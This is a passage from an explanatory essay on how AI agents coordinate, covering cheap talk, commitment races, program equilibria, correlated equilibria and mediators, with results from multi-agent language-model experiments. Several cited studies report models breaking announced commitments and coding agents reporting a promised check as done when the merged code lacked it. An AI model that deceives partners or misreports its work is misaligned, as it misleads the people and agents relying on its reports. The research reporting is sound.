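Messages helped in every case, so Aumann's conclusion is too strong as a prediction about people. But Clark and colleagues found that the payoffs matter in the way he expected. People announced stag about equally often in both of their games. When both players had announced it, they chose stag over 96% of the time in the game where hare pays the same whatever the other player does, but less than half the time in the game with Aumann's structure. In that second game, messages also raised the share of encounters in which one player hunted stag and the other hunted hare from 27% to 47%.

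Charness also tested Farrell's reply by having senders choose their action before writing the message. Both players then hunted stag only 38% of the time, compared with 86% when the message came first. Honesty alone does not explain the higher figure, because the same kind of written message did little in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where senders announced cooperation 79% of the time but players cooperated only 10%.

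It is less clear whether one player or both should speak. In Agranov's experiment, two-way messages did worse than one-way messages because players hunted stag only if both had announced it, and just 62% of pairs did. Charness repeated Clark and colleagues' second game with one-way messages and saw both players hunt stag 84% of the time, though with students in Barcelona instead of Manchester. In Cooper and colleagues' game, two-way messages did better, perhaps because a second announcement reassures a speaker who is afraid of hunting alone. Developers designing a channel for their agents can't assume that letting everyone speak is best.

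### Coding agents that talk

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The two features were compatible but often required changes to the same code. Each agent worked on its own copy and saw only its own instructions, but the two could message each other at any time. A pair succeeded if their changes merged and the result passed the tests for both features.

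Across five models, pairs succeeded about 30% less often than a single agent that built both features. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were leading models in 2025, succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four.

Removing the message channel made no significant difference to the success rate, even though agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages did help to prevent clashing edits. Most models used them to agree on who would edit which lines, and clashes then occurred less often, in 29% of runs that opened with a plan and 51% of those that did not. Dividing up the lines is close to pure coordination, since many divisions would work, and theory predicts that talk will help in such cases.

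But agents that stayed out of each other's way could still write incompatible code. In one case, they agreed on line numbers but never discussed what values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong expectations about the partner** | 42% | An agent heard its partner's plan but carried on as if the partner's code would not exist |
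| **Broken commitments** | 32% | An agent promised a check on certain lines and reported it as done, but the merged program lacked it |
| **Poor communication** | 26% | An agent asked its partner which approach it preferred and got no answer |

In another example from Stanford HAI, one agent warned that adding a certain section would cause a conflict, and its partner replied that it would add the complete section. A clearer message would not have helped, because the partner had received the warning and went ahead anyway.

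The broken commitments did so much damage because neither agent could see the other's copy of the code. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training adds to the problem by teaching models to distrust claims they cannot check. That is sensible with a user who may be trying to mislead them, but agents working on separate copies have to trust some of each other's claims. Successful pairs tended to make specific agreements, such as exact line ranges. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the relevant code into their messages so that their partners can check their promises.

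### Does talk help language models choose an equilibrium?

Simple games make it easier to isolate the effect of messages. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) paired copies of four small open-weight models for ten rounds of each of four games. In half the runs, each agent sent a one-sentence message before every round. In the Stag Hunt, messages cut the rate at which agents switched actions between rounds by 38.7 percentage points. Average payoffs rose in all four games.

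But the rate fell even further, by 43.5 points, in a game called Harmony, where one action is better whatever the partner does, so there is no equilibrium selection problem for messages to solve. Without messages, two of the models usually switched actions every round, in Harmony as in the other games. Much of the benefit of messages therefore seems to come from making erratic agents steadier.

In other tests, messages helped little or even did some harm. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), they had no visible effect on cooperation in Snowdrift, a game much like Chicken, and reduced it in a Stag Hunt between agents with different assigned personalities. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), Llama 4 agents playing a version of Bach or Stravinsky in English or Arabic often did slightly better without messages. The Opus 5 teams that ran a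 clinic's calendar in *Worse Together* used a more capable model and also did better without messages.

One reason may be that models disagree about what an announcement means. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned nine models announcements to make in six games, then let them choose their actions privately. The models departed from the announcements 56.6% of the time. In most of these cases, their reasoning showed no sign that they had noticed breaking a promise. Because the researchers chose the announcements, this figure doesn't measure how often models lie about their own plans.

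In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents write their own announcements in groups of five that played for ten rounds. Depending on the game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke its word 0% to 62% of the time, Llama 4 Maverick 10% to 99% and GPT-5.2 15% to 97%. Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in Weakest Link, a relative of the Stag Hunt in which the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward. In that game, the other two models broke theirs less often as the rounds went on.

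Mixed groups did badly in a game where five diners split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order an expensive dish. Each diner's payoff is 3 if all order cheap dishes and 2 if all order expensive ones. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62, and this gap appeared in the first round and never closed. The Llama agent behaved as if announcements were binding, so it ordered a cheap dish when the others said they would. The Claude agents ordered expensive dishes regardless of what anyone had announced.

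The gaps were much smaller in games closer to pure coordination, where an agent gains little at others' expense by breaking its word. Still, whether an announcement binds the speaker is a matter of convention, and agents from different developers may follow different conventions. A shared communication protocol that specified only the form of the messages would not settle this.

### Racing to commit

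A player can make an announcement credible by binding itself to it. Suppose the row player in Bach or Stravinsky buys a non-refundable ticket for Bach and shows it to the column player. The column player's best reply is to go to Bach too, so they meet and neither has to guess. This works if the column player sees the commitment in time, believes it is final and has not already made a conflicting one.

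The player who commits first gets its favourite outcome, so both have a reason to hurry. This is called a commitment race. If both buy tickets before either sees what the other has done, each sits alone and gets 0. In Chicken, two cars crash if they lock their controls on "go" at the same moment.

Being able to commit moves the selection problem to an earlier stage. Suppose each car in Chicken can either commit to going or wait, and if both wait, they toss a coin to decide who goes, for an expected payoff of 1.5 each.

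| | Commit | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit** | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| **Wait** | 1, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Each car does best to commit if the other waits, and to wait if the other commits, so the cars are playing another game of Chicken over who commits.

How tempting it is to commit depends on what happens if neither car does. In the equilibrium where both cars use the same strategy, each commits about 4% of the time if they would otherwise toss a coin. If they would otherwise play the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 0.15 to each, they each commit 14% of the time. A fair procedure that both sides trust makes a race to commit less likely, but both still have a reason to race.

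With AI agents, the race can begin before the agents exist, because a developer can build a commitment into an agent's design. The developer may then know very little about the other agents that its agent will meet. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a similar danger in bargaining. A principal often gains by sending a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than it is, and it can shape an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a person's. If every principal builds a tough negotiator, they may destroy the gains they were bargaining over.

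A safer commitment would depend on what the other agent has committed to, for example "I will yield if you have committed to going, and otherwise I will follow the coin toss." An agent can use such a rule only if it can inspect the other agent's commitments.

### Programs that read programs

Software can make such inspection possible, because one program can read another's code before acting. In a program game, each principal submits a program to play on its behalf. Each program receives the other's code as input and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither principal can gain by submitting a different program. Hadfield and Koh note that Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004 and showed that it allows cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

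The simplest program that achieves this cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both principals submit it, both programs cooperate and each principal gets 2. If only one submits it, that program defects, so the other principal gets at most 1. Neither principal needs to trust the other or expect to meet it again.

But the rule compares text, not intentions. Suppose two companies each write a program that follows it, but one adds a comment or names a variable differently. The programs are then not identical, so both defect. If X and Y are the two versions, the companies face this choice.

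| | Company 2 submits X | Company 2 submits Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 submits X** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Company 1 submits Y** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

This has the same structure as the format game. The companies have escaped the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they now have to agree on every character of a text.

They also have to agree on an outcome, because many outcomes can be equilibria. Program games have a folk theorem much like the one for repeated games. Any outcome that gives each player more than the other could limit it to is the result of some program equilibrium. Each program plays its part in that outcome if the other program is the expected one, and otherwise does whatever hurts the other player most. Unlike the theorem for repeated games, this one doesn't require patient players, because the punishment comes in the same round.

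In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee itself a payoff of 1. So in one program equilibrium, the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates two-thirds of the time, for expected payoffs of 1.33 and 2.33. Another reverses the roles, and in a third both always cooperate. The original game had only one equilibrium, a bad one, and readable code adds many better ones but does not determine which one the programs will play. In some games, it also adds equilibria that are worse for everyone than the original ones. Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) warn in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* that full transparency can make equilibrium selection very difficult.

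Full transparency is also rare in practice and poorly suited to modern AI. A neural network would need an input as large as itself to read another network of the same size, but most successful models are far larger than their inputs.

### Cooperating with similar agents

Oesterheld and colleagues replace the full code with a single number that measures how differently the two agents make the decision at hand. A trusted third party might supply the number, or the agents might learn that they came from the same code base. Each agent cooperates if the number is at or below a threshold its principal has chosen.

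In their example, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The number each agent sees is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is zero and both agents always cooperate.

Suppose one principal lowers its threshold to 0.9 so that its agent defects a little more often. The gap is now 0.1, so its agent cooperates only if the error is at most 0.8, and it defects 20% of the time. Each defection adds 1 to the principal's payoff, for an average gain of 0.2. But the other agent also responds to the gap and now defects 10% of the time. Each of those defections lowers the first principal's payoff by 3, for an average loss of 0.3. The change leaves the first principal worse off by 0.1 on average, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

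This kind of cooperation tolerates small differences. If one company chooses a threshold of 1 and the other chooses 0.95, their agents cooperate 95% and 90% of the time. Two programs that cooperate only when their text is identical would never cooperate if their text differed even slightly.

The selection problem is smaller but remains. In this example, any threshold above 0 and up to 1 gives an equilibrium if both principals choose it, and there are also equilibria in which both agents always defect. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a class of symmetric games that includes this one and for measures of difference that meet certain conditions, only one equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, and it treats both players alike. But they also prove that the right measure can support any outcome that full transparency supports. Whoever designs the measure therefore strongly influences which equilibria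 are possible.

Learning does not reliably find the good equilibria. When Oesterheld and colleagues started neural networks from random weights and trained each in turn to do its best against the other, the networks usually ended up defecting. They reached partial cooperation only after earlier training to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents.

### Simulating the other agent

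A program can also run its partner's code and respond to what the partner would do. Hadfield and Koh cite recent work on this idea by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025). But if each program simulates the other, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on forever.

A small amount of randomness solves this. Suppose a program cooperates 5% of the time without simulating anything, and otherwise simulates its partner's play against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations lasts about 20 steps on average and always ends in cooperation. Each program in the chain copies that result, so both programs cooperate. Against a program that always defects, this program cooperates only 5% of the time. With the usual payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 3 for defecting against a cooperator, the defector gets 1.1 on average,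 compared with the 2 it would get by cooperating.

Because the program responds to behaviour and not to text, two companies can write their versions in different programming languages and still cooperate. But each company must be able to run the other's program and be sure that the program it runs is the one that will act.

Simulation works well here because both programs default to cooperating. In Bach or Stravinsky, each principal would prefer its own favourite as the default. Suppose each program picks its own principal's favourite 5% of the time and otherwise copies its partner's choice in a simulation. If every simulation draws its own random numbers, the two programs meet only about half the time, barely more often than in the mixed equilibrium. Each can predict the other's probabilities almost perfectly, but to meet reliably they need either a shared default or a random draw that both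 can see.

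## Correlated signals and mediators

Two people who prefer different concerts can avoid going to separate ones by tossing a coin that both can see. In 1974, the economist Robert Aumann generalised this idea to a shared device that gives each player a recommendation, which the player then decides whether to follow. Such a device can coordinate agents that have never met, but only if they all follow the same one.

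### A traffic light

In the earlier game of Chicken, a car gets 2 for going first and 1 for following. Both cars get 0 if they both yield and −10 if they crash. Suppose a traffic light shows green to one car and red to the other, with equal chances. A car that sees green expects the other to stop, so it gets 2 by going and 0 by yielding. A car that sees red expects the other to go, so it gets 1 by yielding and −10 by going. So neither car gains by ignoring the light if the other obeys it, even without enforcement. Each car gets 1.5 on average, about ten times what it gets in the mixed equilibrium.

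More generally, a device picks a combination of actions at random, using probabilities that all the players know, and recommends to each player its own part. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, calls this a correlated equilibrium if no player expects to gain by disobeying while the others obey. With two players, let *p*(*j*, *k*) be the probability that the device recommends action *j* to player 1 and action *k* to player 2, and let *h*(*j*, *k*) be player 1's payoff from those actions. Player 1's obedience condition is

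Σₖ *p*(*j*, *k*) × [*h*(*j*, *k*) − *h*(*q*, *k*)] ≥ 0 for every recommendation *j* and every alternative *q*.

The sum compares following *j* with playing *q* instead, weighting each of player 2's actions by how often it accompanies *j*. The same kind of condition applies to player 2.

Every Nash equilibrium meets these conditions, because it is the special case in which the players' recommendations are independent. Any public lottery over Nash equilibria, such as the traffic light, also meets them.

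Aumann also questioned why players would expect one another to play a particular Nash equilibrium. Each plays its part because it expects the other to, which he called "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling". He proved that players' choices form a correlated equilibrium if they start from the same prior and it is common knowledge that they all maximise their expected payoffs given what they know. Agents from different developers may not share a prior, as Clifton's example of the threatener and the target showed. Even if they do, the theorem does not determine which correlated equilibrium they will play.

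### When private signals beat public ones

Aumann's best-known example is a version of Chicken with different payoffs from the one above. Here both players do fairly well if both yield.

| | Yield | Go |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Go** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each player yields with probability 2/3. A mediator (a trusted third party) can do better by privately recommending an action to each player and never telling both to go.

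| How the players choose | Both yield | One goes | Both go | Expected payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public coin toss over who goes** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| **Mixed equilibrium** | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4.67 |
| **Private recommendations, equal weights** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 5 |
| **Private recommendations, best weights** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 5.25 |

With equal weights, the mediator picks each of the three combinations without a crash one-third of the time. A player who hears "go" knows that the other heard "yield", so they get 7 by going and would get 6 by yielding. A player who hears "yield" thinks the other is equally likely to have heard "go" or "yield". Yielding then gives them 4 on average and going gives them 3.5, so following the recommendation is better in both cases.

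With the best weights, the mediator tells both players to yield half the time, and a quarter of the time it tells each one to go while the other yields. "Go" is still worth following, for the same reason as before. A player who hears "yield" now thinks the other will yield with probability 2/3, so yielding and going both have an average payoff of 4.67, and the player has no reason to prefer either. A cautious mediator could tell both to yield 48% of the time, which lowers each player's average payoff by only 0.03 and makes obeying strictly better.

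No mediator that treats the players alike can get them more than 5.25 each. Let *x* be the probability that both are told to yield, with the remaining probability split evenly between the two cases in which only one is told to go. The total payoff is 9 + 3*x*, so a larger *x* is better for both. But a player told to yield will obey only if 6*x* + (1 − *x*) is at least 7*x*, so *x* can't exceed 1/2. Sometimes telling both to go would only lower the total.

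The recommendations work because they are private. A player told to yield has reason to do so because the other player may have been told to go. If both could see that the mediator had told both to yield, each would go, since going while the other yields gives a payoff of 7 instead of 6. A public signal can therefore only select among Nash equilibria, and none of those has a total payoff above 9.33.

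Keeping recommendations private conflicts with making agents transparent to one another. Readable code can help agents cooperate, but two agents that could read each other's recommendations would lose the benefit of private ones. Some games offer no such benefit. In the Chicken game with the traffic light, the agents get nothing if both yield, so a public light already achieves the highest possible total payoff.

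### Computing the best correlated equilibrium

In a small game, a computer can find the best correlated equilibrium by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum of unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. Here the unknowns are the probabilities of the combinations of actions, and the limits are the obedience conditions. Aumann's Chicken has four of each. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) solves this program and confirms that 10.5, or 5.25 each, is the highest total these conditions allow. Nash equilibria are harder to compute because the players must randomise independently, so the conditions contain products of unknown probabilities.

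The difficulty grows with the number of players, because fifty agents with two actions each have more than a quadrillion possible combinations of actions. In 2008, the computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden showed how to find a correlated equilibrium efficiently in many large games with a compact description. But they proved that finding the best one is NP-hard in most types of game they studied, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. One exception was games where a player's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others choose each action, as in a large Stag Hunt.

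Someone also has to define "best". *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure* (2026) describes a coordinator that minimises a "system-level cost" subject to the obedience conditions. The coordinator can then calculate which equilibrium to select, but only after someone has chosen the cost function and found out every agent's payoffs.

### Regret matching

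Agents can also reach correlated equilibria without a mediator or knowledge of one another's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000) introduced a learning rule called regret matching. After each round, a player calculates how much higher its payoff would have been if it had used another action every time it used its current one. It then switches to that action with probability proportional to this regret, and otherwise repeats its current action.

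Suppose two agents in the format game use different formats in the first round. Each would have earned 1 more by using the other format. Suppose also that this much regret makes an agent switch with probability 0.4. They match in the second round if exactly one switches, which happens 48% of the time. Once they match, neither has positive regret, so both keep using that format.

If all players use regret matching, the frequencies of their combinations of actions approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. Everyone reacts to the same history of play, which serves as the shared signal, so nobody has to issue recommendations. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* adapts the rule for players who know only their own actions and the payoffs they have received. Their theorem about uncoupled learning, described earlier, is consistent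 with these results because it concerns Nash equilibria, which are harder to reach.

These guarantees are about averages. Play in individual rounds may never settle, and the averages may keep moving around within the set. Nothing steers them towards a good part of it. In the Stag Hunt, if two agents both start by hunting hare, each earns 3 and would have earned 0 by hunting stag, so they have no regret and hunt hare forever.

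Many common learning methods guarantee even less. If all players are no-regret learners, their average play approaches a larger set, the coarse correlated equilibria. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, following the recommendations is at least as good as committing to a fixed action before hearing them, but a player may still gain by disobeying a particular recommendation. The two kinds of equilibrium differ only when some player has more than two actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* places bandit and policy-gradient methods, two large families of reinforcement learning, among those with the weaker guarantee.

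### Mediators that act for the players

A mediator that only gives advice can't help in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player told to cooperate does better by defecting, whatever the other does. This holds even when following the advice would benefit both players. In Aumann's example, a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator gets 0, so tossing a coin to decide who defects would give each player 3 on average, more than the 2 from mutual cooperation.

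A mediator that acts for players can change this. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe mediators that announce in advance what they will do, then let each player either delegate its decision or act for itself. Suppose a mediator promises to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. With the usual payoffs, the game becomes the following.

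| | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever the other player does, delegating is now at least as good as defecting, and it is better if the other player delegates. It is an equilibrium for both players to delegate, and each then gets 2.

Tewolde and colleagues prove more generally that if some outcome is better for every player than a Nash equilibrium of the original game, a suitable mediator can make it an equilibrium outcome. The mediator carries out the better outcome if everyone delegates and otherwise plays the old equilibrium for those who did delegate. But this doesn't remove the bad equilibria. In the table above, if both players defect, neither can gain by changing alone.

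### How models do without a mediator

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested how often language models reach the best joint outcome and whether a mediator or another arrangement helps. They had GPT-5.1 take the risks that involve strategic interaction from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks, and turn them into scenarios based on six simple games. After filtering, they had 1,535 scenarios. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. When two people classified a sample of 30 scenarios by game, they agreed on 26.

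Each of 15 models advised both sides of every scenario without seeing its advice to the other side. The advice succeeded if the two recommended actions produced the highest total payoff, which happened in 61% of cases overall. Cobben and colleagues also paired advice from different models, and the last column shows how this changed the success rate, in percentage points.

| Game | Scenarios | Success when one model advises both sides | Change when different models do |
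|---|---|---|---|
| **No Conflict (one action is best for everyone)** | 28 | 100% | 0 |
| **Coordination** | 180 | 80% | −8 |
| **Chicken** | 379 | 77% | −1 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 317 | 57% | −7 |
| **Bach or Stravinsky** | 141 | 47% | +6 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 490 | 47% | −13 |

In some of these failures, the agents reached an equilibrium, but a worse one. In the Stag Hunt, 76% of pairs reached one of the two equilibria, including about 19% that both chose hare. The other 24% made different choices. A mediator would need to give the pairs that chose hare a reason to trust each other, and give the mismatched pairs a common plan. Models also varied widely. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 85% of Stag Hunts and GPT-5.2 in only 31%.

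The high score in Chicken also needs careful interpretation, because only 13% of pairs were in equilibrium. Pairs usually succeeded by both yielding, which typically gives the highest total but is not an equilibrium, since either agent would gain by going while the other yielded. These models usually yielded, but their developers could not count on another company's agent to do the same.

Pairing different models lowered the average success rate by six points. The models that did best with themselves lost the most, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 21 points, largely because other models defected when it cooperated. The exception was Bach or Stravinsky, where a model that advises both sides often tells each to insist on its own favourite. Pairing different models makes it less likely that both sides will insist.

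In Coordination scenarios, models often relied on the order of the options. For example, when two hospitals had to choose between standards called Alpha and Beta, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Alpha because it came first in the alphabet and in the story. Shuffling the options lowered success by 10.5 points on average, but by only three to six points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Picking the first option fails if two agents receive the options in different orders.

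### Five remedies in a prompt

Cobben and colleagues then tested five arrangements with six of the models, only by adding a few sentences to each story, in four different styles. Nobody sent a message, signed a contract or ran a mediator. Before these additions, pairs achieved the highest total payoff 62% of the time and were in equilibrium 44% of the time.

| Arrangement | What the added text describes | Change in how often pairs are in equilibrium |
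|---|---|---|
| **Message** | The other side has announced what it will do | +8 points |
| **Contract** | The other side has signed a binding contract to take a certain action | +10 points |
| **Penalties** | Both sides have signed a contract, and departing from it is costly | −2 points |
| **Payments** | The other side will pay for a certain action | −5 points |
| **Mediator** | A respected mediator has privately recommended a certain action | −2 points |

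All five mechanisms raised the share of pairs with the highest total payoff. The mediator raised it most, by 31 percentage points, and contracts raised it least, by 3.

In Chicken, however, contracts raised the crash rate from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%. Each model was told that its partner had committed to yield, but not that it had made any commitment itself. Many models therefore went ahead, which is the best reply to a partner that really will yield. A real contract would have bound at least one side to yield, so this result is weak evidence against contracts. It does show what can happen when two agents each act on a false report of the other's commitment.

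The mediator's success is also hard to interpret. Cobben and colleagues define a mediator as one that uses a known random device, but the text they added mentions no such device. It recommends that each side play its part in the outcome with the highest product of the two sides' gains. In Chicken, it tells both to yield every time, which fails the obedience condition. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it tells both to cooperate, which no adviser can make an equilibrium. These two games make up 57% of the scenarios, so much of the gain may come from the models' willingness to follow respectable advice even when their own side would do better by ignoring it. In Coordination, the Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, however, the recommended outcome is an equilibrium, so even a selfish agent has reason to follow the advice if it expects the other to.

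### Mediators designed by the models

Tewolde and colleagues implemented their arrangements, so models could delegate to a mediator or accept a contract. They tested six models in every combination on four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game with the same payoffs as the four lowest levels of the earlier quality game. They told each model to maximise its own points. Under the mediator arrangement, each model proposed a mediator, all the models voted, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator. Contracts worked the same way, except that they specified payments between players and took effect only if everyone accepted.

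In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The third column shows the result of a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. For comparison, the researchers also ran a Stag Hunt, in which the highest average payoff was 5.

| Arrangement | Average score in the dilemmas | Score after users switch | Average payoff in the Stag Hunt |
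|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 | 3.67 |
| **Reputation, with partners' own records** | 0.32 | – | 4.96 |
| **Reputation, with earlier partners' records too** | 0.23 | – | 4.89 |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 0.59 | 0.99 | 4.79 |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 | 4.71 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 | 4.33 |

Contracts ranked last among the remedies in Cobben and colleagues' test and first here, but the two tests define contracts differently. Here a contract is an enforced set of payments that all the players have accepted. Without help, the models here also cooperated far less than those in Cobben and colleagues' test, where pairs cooperated in 47% of Prisoner's Dilemmas presented as stories. The stories probably account for much of the difference, because pairs defected in about 91% of cases when Cobben and colleagues removed them and showed only the payoffs.

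The ranking changes in the Stag Hunt, where the better outcome is already an equilibrium and the models only have to select it. Letting models see a partner's record, the least effective arrangement in the dilemmas, worked best here. Contracts worked worst, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did about as badly with them as with no arrangement. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models. An arrangement that changes incentives is therefore not necessarily the best for selecting among equilibria.

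Some models also failed to use a good mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best option and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Its average score with mediators was 0.24, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored above 0.85. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may be weak evidence about current agents.

### Choosing the mediator

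Tewolde and colleagues held a vote because letting agents choose freely among several similar mediators would have created a severe coordination problem of its own. In the traffic light example, if two companies' cars followed separate lights, each independently green half the time, both cars would have a green light at a quarter of their meetings and crash.

| | Company 2 follows X | Company 2 follows Y |
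|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 follows X** | 1.5, 1.5 | −1.75, −1.75 |
| **Company 1 follows Y** | −1.75, −1.75 | 1.5, 1.5 |

This is the format game again, and following different lights is worse than having no light and playing the mixed equilibrium. The companies still gain from agreeing on a light, because one agreement can settle every later encounter at every crossing. Without a light, they would need a convention for each kind of encounter.

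Choosing a mediator is harder when the mediators follow different rules of fairness, as in the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, because parties who disagree about fairness will then disagree about which mediator to use. A vote doesn't remove the difficulty, because the parties must first accept the voting rule. Tewolde and colleagues imposed the voting rule in their experiment and broke ties at random.

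Even a single mediator that everyone recognises can fail if agents doubt that others will follow its recommendations. In the earlier Stag Hunt, a recommendation to hunt stag is worth following only if an agent thinks its partner is more than 75% likely to follow it too. The recommendation can raise the agent's estimate of that likelihood, but it doesn't lower the 75% threshold.

Agents can sometimes do without a mediator. For example, two agents can each pick 0 or 1 at random and reveal their numbers at the same moment. If the numbers match, agent 1 goes first, and otherwise agent 2 does. Neither can influence the odds as long as the other picks at random. If they can't reveal the numbers at exactly the same time, each can first send the other an encrypted copy of its number, which it can't change later. This method creates only a public signal, so it can't provide the average payoff of 5.25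 that private recommendations achieve in Aumann's Chicken. The agents also have to agree on the procedure and on which of them is agent 1.

### When the signal is wrong

A player who receives a private recommendation can't see whether the mediator is using the agreed probabilities. In Aumann's Chicken, a mediator that secretly favours player 1 could always tell player 1 to go and player 2 to yield. Both would obey, with player 1 getting 7 and player 2 getting 2. In a single encounter, player 2 could not distinguish the mediator's bias from bad luck.

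Even a well-meaning mediator has a reason to cheat. If it told both players to yield 60% of the time instead of 50%, and they obeyed, each would get 5.4 instead of 5.25. But a player who found out would expect 5 from obeying a "yield" and 5.25 from going, so they would stop obeying. Players therefore need some way to check the probabilities, such as an audit of past recommendations. A later section discusses who might run a mediator and who might check it.

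In Cobben and colleagues' stories, the models readily followed the respected mediator. This is a risk, since an agent that obeys a recommendation because it sounds authoritative would also obey an impostor. An agent should at least check where the recommendation came from and whether following it makes sense if the other side follows the one it received.

A shared signal also creates a single point of failure. Suppose the traffic light sometimes shows green to both drivers by mistake. A driver who sees green should go only if they are at least 11/13 sure that the other sees red, and they can be that sure only if the light fails no more than once in 12 times. Above that rate, a driver who knows how unreliable the light is does better to yield on green, so following the light is no longer an equilibrium. Drivers who don't know will keep going on green and crashing when the light fails. If one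 company runs the lights at every crossing, a single faulty update could cause crashes at all of them at once.

A signal can also become outdated even when nothing malfunctions. *Position* (2026), a paper on teams of learning agents, points out that the classical theory assumes one mediator with one fixed set of probabilities for one game. If the payoffs change, perhaps because one car is now carrying a patient to hospital, the old recommendations may no longer be worth following or lead to a good outcome. A mediator that updates the recommendations needs current information about every agent, which gives it more influence and attackers more to tamper with.

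An outage is easier to handle than a false signal, because agents can notice it. Developers can program their cars to yield whenever the light is dark, but the cars then need a second way to decide who goes first, such as a traffic rule they already share.

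## Agreements between developers, technical standards and institutions

Developers could decide how their agents will coordinate before the agents meet, either by agreeing among themselves or by following a standard or an institution's rules. Traffic lights work in a similar way, because drivers accept them before they reach the crossing.

### Three degrees of agreement

Clifton's three options differ in how much the developers settle in advance.

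| What the developers agree on | What remains unsettled | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Build one joint system** | Encounters with systems from developers that did not join | Merging rival teams and choosing one set of goals |
| **Build separate but compatible systems** | Situations the developers did not foresee | Making the systems' learned behaviour compatible |
| **Use common procedures in high-stakes encounters** | Everyday encounters | Recognising a high-stakes encounter in time |

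Compatibility is hard to specify because a neural network's idea of fairness and its prior beliefs are implicit in what it has learned, not written directly by developers. Torges therefore expects developers to agree on what shapes those ideas and beliefs, such as the rewards and environments used in training, or the instructions for people who rate how agents bargain.

One procedure for high-stakes encounters is collaborative game specification. Each agent reports its own model of the situation, including the options and what each outcome is worth. The developers choose in advance a method for combining these reports into one game and a rule for picking the outcome. Torges compares this to the hotline between Moscow and Washington, set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed that the two governments needed a better way to communicate.

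### Why developers may find agreement easier

Torges argues that developers may agree more easily than their later, more capable systems would, partly because developers know less. They know that a clash would be bad, but they can't easily tell which rule will favour their own system.

Suppose two developers must choose between rules A and B. If they choose the same rule, one gets 3 and the other gets 2, as in the game Bach or Stravinsky. If they choose different rules, both get 0. How a developer views the choice depends on how sure it is that A will favour its own system.

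| Probability that A favours its system | Expected payoff if both choose A | Expected payoff if both choose B |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **60%** | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| **100%** | 3 | 2 |

At 50%, the developers have a pure coordination problem, which they can solve just by talking. At 60%, either developer can gain at most 0.2 by insisting on its favourite, while a mismatch would mean a loss of at least 2.4.

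Human psychology may help too. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains and to respond weakly to differences between very large numbers, so avoiding a catastrophe may matter more to them than getting a larger share. Torges also cites the political scientist Oran Young, who argued that negotiators manoeuvre for the best deal when they know exactly which deals are possible. When they don't know, they have to explore together, and may settle for an acceptable deal even if a better one was possible.

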